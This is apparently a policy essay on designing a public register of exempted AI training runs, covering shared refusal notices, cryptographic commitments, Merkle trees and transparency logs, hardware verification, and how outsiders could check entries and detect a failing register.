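Export controls offer a way to stop refused applicants from shopping around. Governments that license sales of weapons and sensitive equipment lose out if they turn down a buyer and a neighbour supplies it, so several groups of them share their refusals:

| Arrangement | What a government must do about another's refusal |
|---|---|
| European Union arms exports | Consult the refusing government before approving an essentially identical deal within three years, and explain in detail if it goes ahead |
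| Australia Group (chemical and biological items) | Consult the refusing government before approving an essentially identical export |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (arms and dual-use goods) | For the most sensitive goods, notify the others after approving a deal that one of them refused in the past three years |

None of these arrangements gives the refusing government a veto. Consultation still makes a government explain itself before the goods leave, but under Wassenaar its partners may not hear about the sale until 60 days later, which would be too late for a 35-day AI run.

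EU governments must keep one another's refusals confidential and may not use them for commercial advantage, since a notice reveals who wanted to buy what. A yearly public report gives the number of refusals for each destination and the numbered criteria behind them. Readers can see, for example, that EU governments refused several licences for a country on human-rights grounds, but not which companies applied.

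A register needs a similar rule if more than one authority can grant exemptions or if states sponsor the applications. An essentially identical run is hard to define, but a workable test would be a similar purpose combined with either the same owners or the same starting model. The test should not require the same size, because a developer refused 3×10^24 FLOP in one country could then ask for 2.5×10^24 in the next. Each notice should go out on the day of the refusal, and any government that receives a matching application within a year should have to consult before it sponsors the run.

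Rivals would read the notices too, so a notice should name only the applicant and its owners, the starting model, the requested FLOP and the general purpose. Details of the method should stay with the inspectors.

### Choosing a form

The granting body will need more than one form of refusal, because a hospital's weak application and a defence ministry's secret one carry different risks:

| Form | What the public learns | When it fits |
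|---|---|---|
| Full reasoned decision | The arguments, the experts' advice and the body's answer, with trade secrets removed | The first case of its kind, or one where officials overrule the experts |
| Short reason with a coded ground | Applicant, size, purpose, code and one sentence of explanation | Ordinary civilian applications |
| Notice to governments only | A numbered placeholder, as for a classified run | Runs whose purpose or method would help others to repeat them |
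| Yearly count | Totals by result | Classified applications, and a check on all the others |

Most refusals should take the short form. A full decision takes weeks to write and gives competitors more information, but the tariff files show why the body should have to write one when it departs from expert advice. This should apply to grants as well as refusals, since the general counsel's unexplained reversal favoured the applicant. Companies should not be able to choose a notice to governments to avoid embarrassment. The body should use one only when it can tell the inspectors what harm a public reason would do.

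Five grounds for refusal would cover most cases: a purpose that is not permitted, an unjustified size, inadequate access for inspectors, safety, and an incomplete or false application. The safety ground should include both weak safeguards and dangerous methods. If dangerous methods had a separate code, spies could use each refusal published under it to identify a promising project.

An application withdrawn after staff have objected in writing should be included in the yearly count, and governments should still receive the notice. Otherwise a developer could withdraw the day before a refusal and apply again in another country.

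For an ordinary case, two sentences are enough. The developer here is as invented as the medical one:

> On 4 March 2030 the granting body refused Developer C, sponsored by State D, permission to train a drug-safety model with 8×10^24 FLOP. It refused on ground 2 (size not justified) because the developer gave no test results showing that a smaller run would fail. Developer C may reapply with such results, and may ask for an independent review until 3 April 2030.

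A reader can compare this entry with the one for the medical run, whose developer reported results from smaller models and still got less FLOP than it asked for. If the body later approved 8×10^24 FLOP for a third company that also had no test results, Developer C would have a strong case for a review.

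## Making withheld details checkable later

The public entry for the medical run leaves out the facts that would help rivals most, such as the training code and the names of the hospitals that supplied records. If a dispute arose two years later, the developer could produce an edited version of these withheld details, and the public could not tell. The developer can rule this out by publishing a commitment in advance, which is a short string computed from the withheld details. The string reveals nothing by itself, but once the developer discloses the details, anyone can check that they produce the same string.

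### From a record to a code

A commitment relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, called its hash. Modern functions typically produce a 256-bit hash, which can be written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but a tiny change, such as 2,001 chips instead of 2,000, gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. Philippe, Glaser and Felten estimate in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that finding two such files by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, a number with 39 digits.

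A hash alone does not always hide the value that was hashed. Suppose the developer publishes the hash of its chip count, which is known to be below 100,000. A rival can hash every number up to 99,999 and look for the match, which takes a laptop less than a second. The public entry narrows the search further, because the run's size and dates imply between about 1,400 and 2,500 chips.

The developer can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the chip count before hashing. With a 256-bit random number, a rival would have to try about 10^77 combinations for each possible count. The developer keeps the number secret until it "opens" the commitment by publishing the fact and the number, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. Each fact needs its own random number, because if they all shared one, opening the first commitment would let a rival guess the other facts.

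### Opening one fact out of ten

Suppose the developer withholds ten facts: the site's address, the number of chips, their serial numbers, the exact FLOP used, the FLOP used each week, the names of the hospitals, the hashes of the training data, the training code and the finished model, and the full results of the liver test. If it put them all in one file and committed to that file, it would have to disclose the whole file to prove any one fact. Committing to each fact separately would avoid this, but the entry would then need ten codes, and longer records would need thousands.

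With a Merkle tree, the developer publishes only one code. It hashes each fact with its random number and does the same with six empty items to make sixteen "leaves". It then hashes the leaves in pairs to get eight codes, hashes those in pairs to get four, and continues until one code remains. This code, called the root, goes in the public entry.

Two years later, a newspaper asks for the exact FLOP, which is the fourth fact. The developer supplies the figure, its random number and four other hashes, and the newspaper does the rest:

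| Step | What the newspaper hashes together | Leaves the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "2.93×10^24 FLOP" and its random number | 4 |
| 2 | The last result and the hash of leaf 3 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | The last result and the hash covering leaves 1 and 2 | 1 to 4 |
| 4 | The last result and the hash covering leaves 5 to 8 | 1 to 8 |
| 5 | The last result and the hash covering leaves 9 to 16 | 1 to 16 |

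If the final result matches the root in the entry, the developer recorded 2.93×10^24 at the time and has not changed it since. The newspaper learns nothing about the address or the hospitals. The method also works for long records, since checking one fact out of a million takes only 20 other hashes.

The six empty leaves hide how many facts the developer has withheld, provided that they have random numbers too. The Merkle tree would work without them. The first eight facts would still need four hashes each, and the last two would need only two each.

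Some of these facts do not exist until the run ends, so the developer would have to file two trees. The first, filed before training starts, would cover the site, the chips, the code and the planned data. If the developer added a large amount of computer code to the data in the third week, the data would no longer match the filed hash. Honest developers also change their data, so the register should let them file a new commitment alongside the old one and explain why.

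### North Korea's sites, one at a time

Philippe and colleagues designed their scheme, published in 2019, for talks between the United States and North Korea. American officials wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites at the outset, but for North Korea that declaration could become a target list if the talks failed. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had already applied the idea to warhead inventories, which most states are reluctant to declare.

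In the 2019 scheme, North Korea would lay a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, over its territory. Each point would have a leaf in a Merkle tree, which would commit North Korea either to details of a site there or to the statement that there is no site. Philippe and colleagues expected only 100 to 200 real sites. At first, North Korea would hand over only the tree's root, a single line of text.

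Each site's record has two layers. The outer layer gives the facility's type, location and status, and a hash of the inner layer. The inner layer gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could reveal the outer layer during one round of talks and the inner layer just before inspectors arrived. Each record also includes a random number from the other side, which proves that North Korea wrote the record after receiving that number.

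Each site that inspectors found to be correctly described would give them more reason to trust the unopened records, especially if they had picked the sites at random. If American officials suspected a site that North Korea had not yet revealed, they could name its coordinates and ask North Korea to open the matching leaf. If the leaf showed that the site had been declared, the site could wait its turn for inspection, but an empty leaf would lead to a special inspection, so leaving a site out would be risky.

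The talks collapsed in 2019, and the scheme remains a proposal. Governments taking part in a moratorium could use the same method to declare their data centres, including classified ones. A state that noticed an unexplained building drawing 20 megawatts could ask the host country to reveal the entry for that address, and would learn nothing about the country's other sites.

A state could do something similar without a treaty partner. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how a state could limit its silo-based missiles and publish cryptographically protected declarations of its silos. A public source of random numbers would select silos from time to time, and satellites could then confirm that they are empty.

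### A log that officials cannot rewrite

A developer's commitment does not stop the granting body from changing its own register. If the medical run had used 4.5×10^24 FLOP, an official friendly to the developer could later raise the ceiling in entry 46 without leaving any sign of the old figure.

Web engineers have dealt with a similar problem. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a file in which a certification authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. If an authority wrongly issues a certificate for the bank's site to a criminal, the bank may never find out. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a system that makes such mistakes visible. Authorities submit certificates to public logs that allow additions but no deletions or changes, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. The bank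 can then search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

Each log is a Merkle tree with certificates as leaves, and it supports two kinds of short proof. An inclusion proof links one certificate to the root, as in the FLOP example. A consistency proof links an old root to a newer one and shows that every earlier entry is still there, unchanged and in the same order. For a register that grew from 46 entries to 100, the consistency proof would need at most eight hashes.

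Laurie and colleagues note that a log can hold any kind of data. If an exemption register used such a log and an official altered entry 46, anyone who had saved the root in 2030 could ask the granting body for a consistency proof, and it could not produce one. The granting body would correct a mistake by adding a new entry that referred to the old one.

Receipts would help prevent secret approvals. Certificate Transparency is meant to lead browsers to eventually reject certificates that do not appear in a log. Data centre operators could similarly refuse to start an exempted run without a receipt showing that it was in the register. An official would then need the operator's help to approve a run in secret.

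Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator could show different versions to different people, each of them consistent, so users still have to trust the log. The granting body could show inspectors a list that included a run and show newspapers one that did not. Readers would discover this if they compared roots, so several governments should save and publish the root at fixed intervals.

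### Secure computers that release only a finding

Some questions must be answered without anyone ever opening the record. The public may want to know whether the medical developer kept computer code below 1 per cent of its training data, but the data contain patients' records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes how rival states could check such things. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and had not yet gone through formal peer review.

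In their framework, organisations confidentially declare their large computing clusters and the work they run on them, including the model's parameters, training data and code. Verifiers have to establish that the chips did the declared work, that it followed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large job, and that no large clusters are hidden.

The declared material would go into a computer that both sides trust. One option is Confidential Computing, a security feature of some AI chips. Each side encrypts its information and gives access only to a program that both have examined, and the chip signs the result. The other option is a small separate cluster, where the inspecting side supplies and guards the machines and the developer's side controls the room and everything that leaves it. Only a small result, such as "complies", comes out, however much information goes in.

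For the medical run, the program could hash the data, code and model and compare the hashes with the developer's commitments. It could then measure the share of computer code in the data and report whether the run kept to its terms. The public would know that inspectors had tested the same material the developer had declared.

Baker and colleagues combine these tools into six layers, each of which could in principle detect cheating on its own:

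| Layer | How it would detect cheating | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they use | On sale in limited form, but probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs development; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show more work than the developer declared, and secure computers repeat samples of it | Needs sensors, secure clusters and better tests for faked records |
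| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon, with unclear reliability |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon, with unclear reliability |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Already in use, but unequal between states |

The chip features have had at least one relevant trial, in which Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations using Confidential Computing. But such hardware has a poor track record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Designers often cannot fix a flaw in a chip after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side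 would also worry that the other had built a secret weakness into its chips.

The framework covers clusters of thousands of chips running for several months, so the medical run, with 2,000 chips for five weeks, is too small for it. Small runs could also go undetected within the margins of error of its technical methods. Whistleblowing, too, works better for large projects. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, any of whom might speak up, while a specialised medical developer might need only a few dozen people. For exempted runs of this size, a register will depend more on site inspections.

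### What newer work adds

Several 2026 papers propose ways to reduce the need for hardware that both the operator and the inspectors trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator stores the original data. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, let each side watch the other's equipment without interfering with it.

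If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. But Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. Their design assumes that data have no other way out of the building, and some hidden channels would remain. The design is also meant for data centres that answer users' requests. A training site sends out much less data, and a developer could run a forbidden job there without the taps revealing it until the results left.

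Under the design in *Training Witnesses* (2026), the developer commits to the model's parameters, the data and the training program's internal state at every training step, and verifiers later challenge some of the steps. The main difficulty is keeping this record short enough to produce and check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such methods, classes cryptographic proofs of training as still needing research and development.

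Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for trusted hardware. They let a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data, and anyone can check the proof in seconds or less. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines them with commitments to track warheads. A developer could similarly prove that the FLOP total it had committed to was below its ceiling, without publishing the total.

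Proving how a model was trained is much harder. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of a light form of post-training takes about a thousand times as long as the step. At that rate, a proof for the 35-day medical run would take about 96 years. The paper also describes a proof that takes less computation and shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on questions chosen by an auditor. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main parts of one short test took just over two minutes. The medical developer could use such a proof to confirm its result on the liver test, but not to show how it trained the model.

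### False records and refused openings

A commitment shows that a record has not changed, but the record may have been false from the start. A developer could use 5,000 chips, record 2,000 and years later reveal a record that matches the commitment. Inspectors would have to count the chips to catch the lie. The commitment still makes lying riskier, because the developer must choose its false figures before it knows what will emerge from power bills or former employees, and it cannot adjust them afterwards.

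Commitments are also of little use if nobody can make the developer open them. *Smart treaties* (2025), a study of agreements that computer code would carry out, concludes that automatic enforcement is hardly possible and that a trusted third party has to arbitrate. The agreement should therefore specify who may demand an opening and when:

- Inspectors could demand any fact at any time.
- Another government could demand a fact if it gave the granting body a reason.
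- The public would get each fact on the date set when the granting body allowed the delay.
- A public lottery could pick some entries each year for inspectors to open and compare with their own evidence.

Suppose ten of the 100 entries in a register each contain a false figure that inspectors would recognise. If they opened 22 entries at random, they would have at least a 90 per cent chance of finding one of the ten. If only one entry were false, their chance would be 22 per cent. Random inspection is therefore much better at catching habitual cheating than a single false entry.

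The same rules could apply to classified runs. A defence ministry that published only a numbered entry could commit to the run's size and purpose, with a date for opening them in, say, ten years. The hash function might fail in that time. Researchers have already produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the commitment stays secure as long as one of them does. Each rival state could then choose a function it trusts.

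A developer could also claim to have lost its random numbers, which are needed to check the withheld details. It should leave a sealed copy with the inspectors, who would also need it if the company went bankrupt. If the developer refuses to reveal a withheld fact, or the record it reveals does not match the register entry, the granting body should treat the entry as false, which would trigger the automatic bar on new exemptions.

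## Checking the register from outside

Inspectors can demand a developer's sealed records, but journalists, researchers and rival companies have only the public entry and whatever other public evidence they can find. They can sometimes catch a contradiction between the two. Finding a run that has no entry is much harder, because they first have to find the building where it takes place.

### Testing entry 46

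A reader can start by checking that entry 46, for the medical run, is complete. Each of its nine fields should contain either the fact or a placeholder with a release date, entries 45 and 47 should exist, and any run that entry 46 lists as related should list entry 46 in return. The reader can also save the root of the register's log to detect later changes. A short program could do all this for the whole register every night and would give definite answers, which the other checks seldom do.

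Checking the entry against the site's capacity takes more judgement. The ceiling and the dates imply between 1,400 and 2,500 chips if the developer trains with 16-bit numbers. But according to *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, most frontier training runs seem to use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. In that case, 700 to 1,250 chips would be enough. The granting body should state which number format its capacity figures assume. Otherwise a reader and a developer could both calculate correctly and get answers that differ by a factor of two.

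The public entry omits the site's address, so the reader has to find it elsewhere, perhaps in a local building permit or an announcement by the company that rents out the chips. Epoch AI estimates a building's power by counting the cooling units outside it and the fans on each one. It expects 80 per cent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

Suppose a researcher traces the medical run to a building and estimates its power at 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so this building could hold about 8,300, or between 6,000 and 11,700 if the estimate is off by a factor of 1.4. But entry 46 puts the site's capacity at less than twice the ceiling, which implies fewer than about 2,500 chips. The researcher may have the wrong building, the entry may be false, or most of the computers inside may not be AI chips. The last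 is quite likely, since Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that more than 80 per cent of data centres' power went to other work. The researcher cannot tell from outside which explanation is right, but has good reason to ask about the discrepancy.

The developer's later models and papers can help outsiders check a run's stated purpose. If the medical model goes on sale, anyone can test how well it predicts liver damage and how well it writes code. A model that programs as well as a general one would be hard to reconcile with the entry's limit of 1 per cent computer code. Papers often describe a model's data and training in more detail than the entry does. Job advertisements can help too, for instance if Developer A is hiring people to write programming exercises for a model while its only registered run concerns drugs. None of this is proof, because the developer might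 have added coding skills later under another permission, or released a small medical model and kept a larger general one to itself.

A released model can also show whether training ended on time. If the medical model can describe a drug warning published in June 2030 without access to the internet, then somebody trained it on new text after the permission expired in April. A small update might be lawful, but the developer should be able to name the register entry that covers it or show that the update was too small to need one.

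Satellite images are less useful for checking dates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how analysts judge whether a site in Inner Mongolia is working. They look for water vapour, parked cars and blurred colours above the cooling fans, which mean the blades are turning. They combine these signs with company statements and local filings to estimate that the site held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026. But their timeline has no observation between 7 June and 18 August, a 72-day gap in which the medical run could start and finish twice. A newspaper could pay for more frequent images, but fans turning on 10 May would show only that something in the building was still running.

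### Looking for runs that have no entry

The public dataset behind the Horinger estimate is the best place to start looking for unlisted runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described a dataset of 13 sites, all in the United States. By early December 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 sites in several countries, with 15.1 gigawatts of power capacity for their computers. It estimated that these sites held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44 per cent, from 86 sites. The ten additional sites raised the share by only two points, partly because the world's total was also growing.

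Analysts recognise an AI data centre by its outdoor cooling equipment, row of backup generators and electrical substation, but they can make mistakes. When Epoch AI's team mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Outsiders may also struggle to repeat the work. Epoch AI publishes its method but, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, does not explain in detail how to read the images. A rival model from SemiAnalysis is available only to paying customers.

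The dataset's main weakness for this purpose is that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts. At Scher and Thiergart's rate, 100 megawatts would supply about 83,000 H100s, and the medical run's 2,000 chips would need only about 2.4. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it would be to find sites of different sizes, as shown in the last column here. The other columns scale up the figures already used for the medical run:

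| H100-equivalents at one site | Power needed | Time to complete the medical run | Can others find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 megawatts | 17 hours | Yes, it is hard to hide and often already in the news |
| 10,000 | 12 megawatts | 7 days | Probably, by intelligence services |
| 1,000 | 1.2 megawatts | 70 days | Unclear |
| Below 100 | Below 0.12 megawatts | Almost two years or longer | Quite difficult |

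These are informed judgements, not results from tests of searching for a deliberately hidden cluster. They also describe what governments could find. A newspaper would be less likely to find a cluster of any size except the largest, and a site with 10,000 chips might escape public notice.

A state could also divide a very large run among small sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, together matching a cluster of 100,000. Each would use about 6 megawatts and would not stand out, because the world already has about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. Researchers have made steady progress in training one model across distant sites. Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to cheat could easily afford to pay, say, 30 per cent more. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before, so a hidden site of a given computing capacity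 needs less power and becomes harder to spot.

For that reason, Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than rely on finding buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, and sellers' records show who bought them. Scher and colleagues rate such records as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters as small as 16 chips, whereas satellites are of little help below 1,000. But only governments can demand the records, so outsiders have to work from estimated totals. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports one from January 2026, based on financial reports and analysts' figures. An error of 1 per cent in that total would be 150,000 chips, enough for 75 clusters the size of the medical developer's.

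Customs records could narrow the search by showing that servers had entered a country, but trade categories often combine AI servers with other computers, and smugglers do not declare their shipments accurately. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, a range that shows how uncertain the number is.

States could help outsiders check the register without naming any site. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each government would give the treaty's agency a list of its chip clusters within 120 days and update it every 90 days. If the agency published each country's total number of chips, researchers could compare it with their own estimates from chip sales. They might notice if 200,000 chips were missing, but not 2,000.

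People who work at a site know more about it than satellite images can show. Building a data centre takes technicians, equipment sellers and electricians as well as AI researchers, and companies often advertise for them. Advertisements for cooling engineers in a town with no known data centre would be worth investigating for a reporter, though they would not show what any computers there were for.

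Whistleblowers could report what the computers were used for. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful to foreign inspectors, who have few other ways to learn about a secret state project. Their draft agreement would protect informants and offer them asylum, but it does not include payments, which might look like rewards for betraying one's country. They expect people inside a secret project to come forward because states would sign such an agreement only if fear of AI were already widespread. This reasoning is weaker for exempted runs. An engineer who knows that a drug-safety model is using twice its permitted computation may see no danger in it and not want to risk losing their job.

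Governments can combine all these sources with intercepted messages and spies. Scher and colleagues also propose inspecting places with unusually high electricity use, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that shipment tracking, inspections, espionage and whistleblower channels face no technological obstacles, while chips that report their own location do not yet exist even as working prototypes. This assessment of readiness does not show how often these methods would catch a cheat.

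### Seeing the building but not the job

Most outside evidence concerns the data centre. Outsiders can estimate the most computation it could perform from its size, cooling and power supply. Its power use reveals little about what is being trained, because the same chips use much the same power for a drug-safety model as for a general one. Epoch AI says that AI companies' deals to rent computing are often secret, so its analysts sometimes cannot tell who uses a site or how much of it they use.

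More detailed power readings would not solve the problem. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably find it hard to identify a job from power use alone if a state were trying to deceive them. Newspapers have only rough figures. Average power draw at the sites in Epoch AI's dataset is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A drop in power at the medical developer's site on 4 April could therefore mean training had ended or technicians were replacing a faulty switch.

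Outsiders can work out limits on what a run could have been, which can show that a register entry is doubtful or impossible but can seldom confirm that it is true. For example, a building with a 1-megawatt supply could hold about 830 H100s, which at half their rated speed would perform about 1.2×10^24 FLOP in 35 days. If the register listed 3×10^24 FLOP for that building in that time, the entry would look wrong, although 8-bit training would close most of the gap. If the building had 3 megawatts, the entry would be plausible, but the run could still be a general model.

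### The right to question an entry

Outsiders who find something doubtful need someone with access to investigate it. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets only governments request this. A government that suspects a breach can notify the state concerned, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, which the draft halves because AI moves quickly. A government that is not satisfied can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site it names. Citizens have no such procedure. The agency may share detailed test results with the public only if its Director-General thinks this may reduce the risk of human extinction, a condition that a mislabelled drug model would not meet.

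An exemption register should let anyone question an entry, or ask about a site that seems to have none. The rules could be short:

- The questioner names the entry or place and attaches some evidence, such as a permit, an image or a test result.
- The granting body acknowledges the question within two days and publishes it beside the entry, without the questioner's name if the person asks for that.
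- It publishes an answer within five days if the run is planned or under way, and within 20 days if the run has ended.
- If the deadline passes, the entry automatically shows "question unanswered", and the question goes to the inspectors and to all the governments in the agreement.

The medical developer would use about a seventh of its permitted FLOP in five days, so there would still be time to stop a bad run. A question should not suspend training by itself. If a question came without evidence, the granting body could dismiss it by publishing a single line. An overdue answer should not count against the developer.

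Even a short answer can give away a secret. Suppose the researcher with the 10-megawatt building asks whether entry 46 is wrong, and the body replies that the medical run is somewhere else. Anyone could then find the run by asking about every data centre in the country until only one was left. It would be safer to reply that inspectors had recounted the site's AI chips and that the published band was correct. If someone asks about an unlisted building, the body could say whether inspectors have accounted for the AI chips there. It should use the same words for civilian and military sites so that the answer does not reveal a classified run.

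The public would still have to trust the officials who give these answers. But a published answer commits the granting body to a definite statement that a former employee or a rival government could later disprove. An inspector, not an official who approved the run, should sign each answer that relies on an inspection.

### Signs of a failing register

A register can also fail gradually, with no single entry that anyone can prove false. Readers can detect this by counting across all the entries each year, separately for each state where the numbers allow:

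| Sign | How to count it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Identical reasons | Share of entries whose reason for the run's size matches another one, ignoring names and figures | One developer with several similar runs |
| Late entries | Share of entries that appeared after training began, by the log's timestamps, and share of outcomes marked "overdue" | A shortage of inspectors in one month |
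| Rising confidentiality claims | Withheld fields as a share of all fields, and share of claims accepted | More runs near the frontier |
| No refusals | Refusals, reduced grants and withdrawals after objections, as a share of applications | Few applications |
| No questions answered | Share of questions that received a new fact by the deadline | Few questions, or questions without evidence |
| Approvals by default | Share of entries whose legal ground is an expired deadline | A sudden rush of applications |
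| Inflated ceilings | FLOP used divided by FLOP allowed, for the typical run | Breakdowns that ended runs early |

South Korea's ten entries for PFOA would score 100 per cent on the first measure because they all gave the same reason. The last measure is meant to detect the pattern that counted against Japan's whaling programme, where catches fell far below the targets. For confidentiality, readers should track the share of entries with claims, not the number of claims, because a register that doubles in size will attract more claims even if companies have not become more secretive.

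Patterns in small numbers of applications or entries can arise by chance. If the granting body normally refuses 5 per cent of applications, it would still have about a 36 per cent chance of refusing none out of 20. With 100 applications, the chance falls below 1 per cent, so a year without refusals would be a warning sign. A rise from 10 to 15 late entries in a hundred could easily be chance, but three such rises in a row probably would not be.

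The granting body should publish the register as a single file that anyone can download, along with every earlier version. Researchers could measure late reporting of clinical trials because the American registry let them download all its records at once. The body should not be the only one to compile statistics from the register, since it would be assessing its own work.

Officials who know the measures can also satisfy them with little effort, for example by refusing one hopeless application a year or having applicants reword a standard reason so that no two entries match. Somebody therefore has to read entries in full as well as count them. Reading twenty random entries a year would take one person a day or two, and a reader who knew the field would soon recognise the same excuse in different words.
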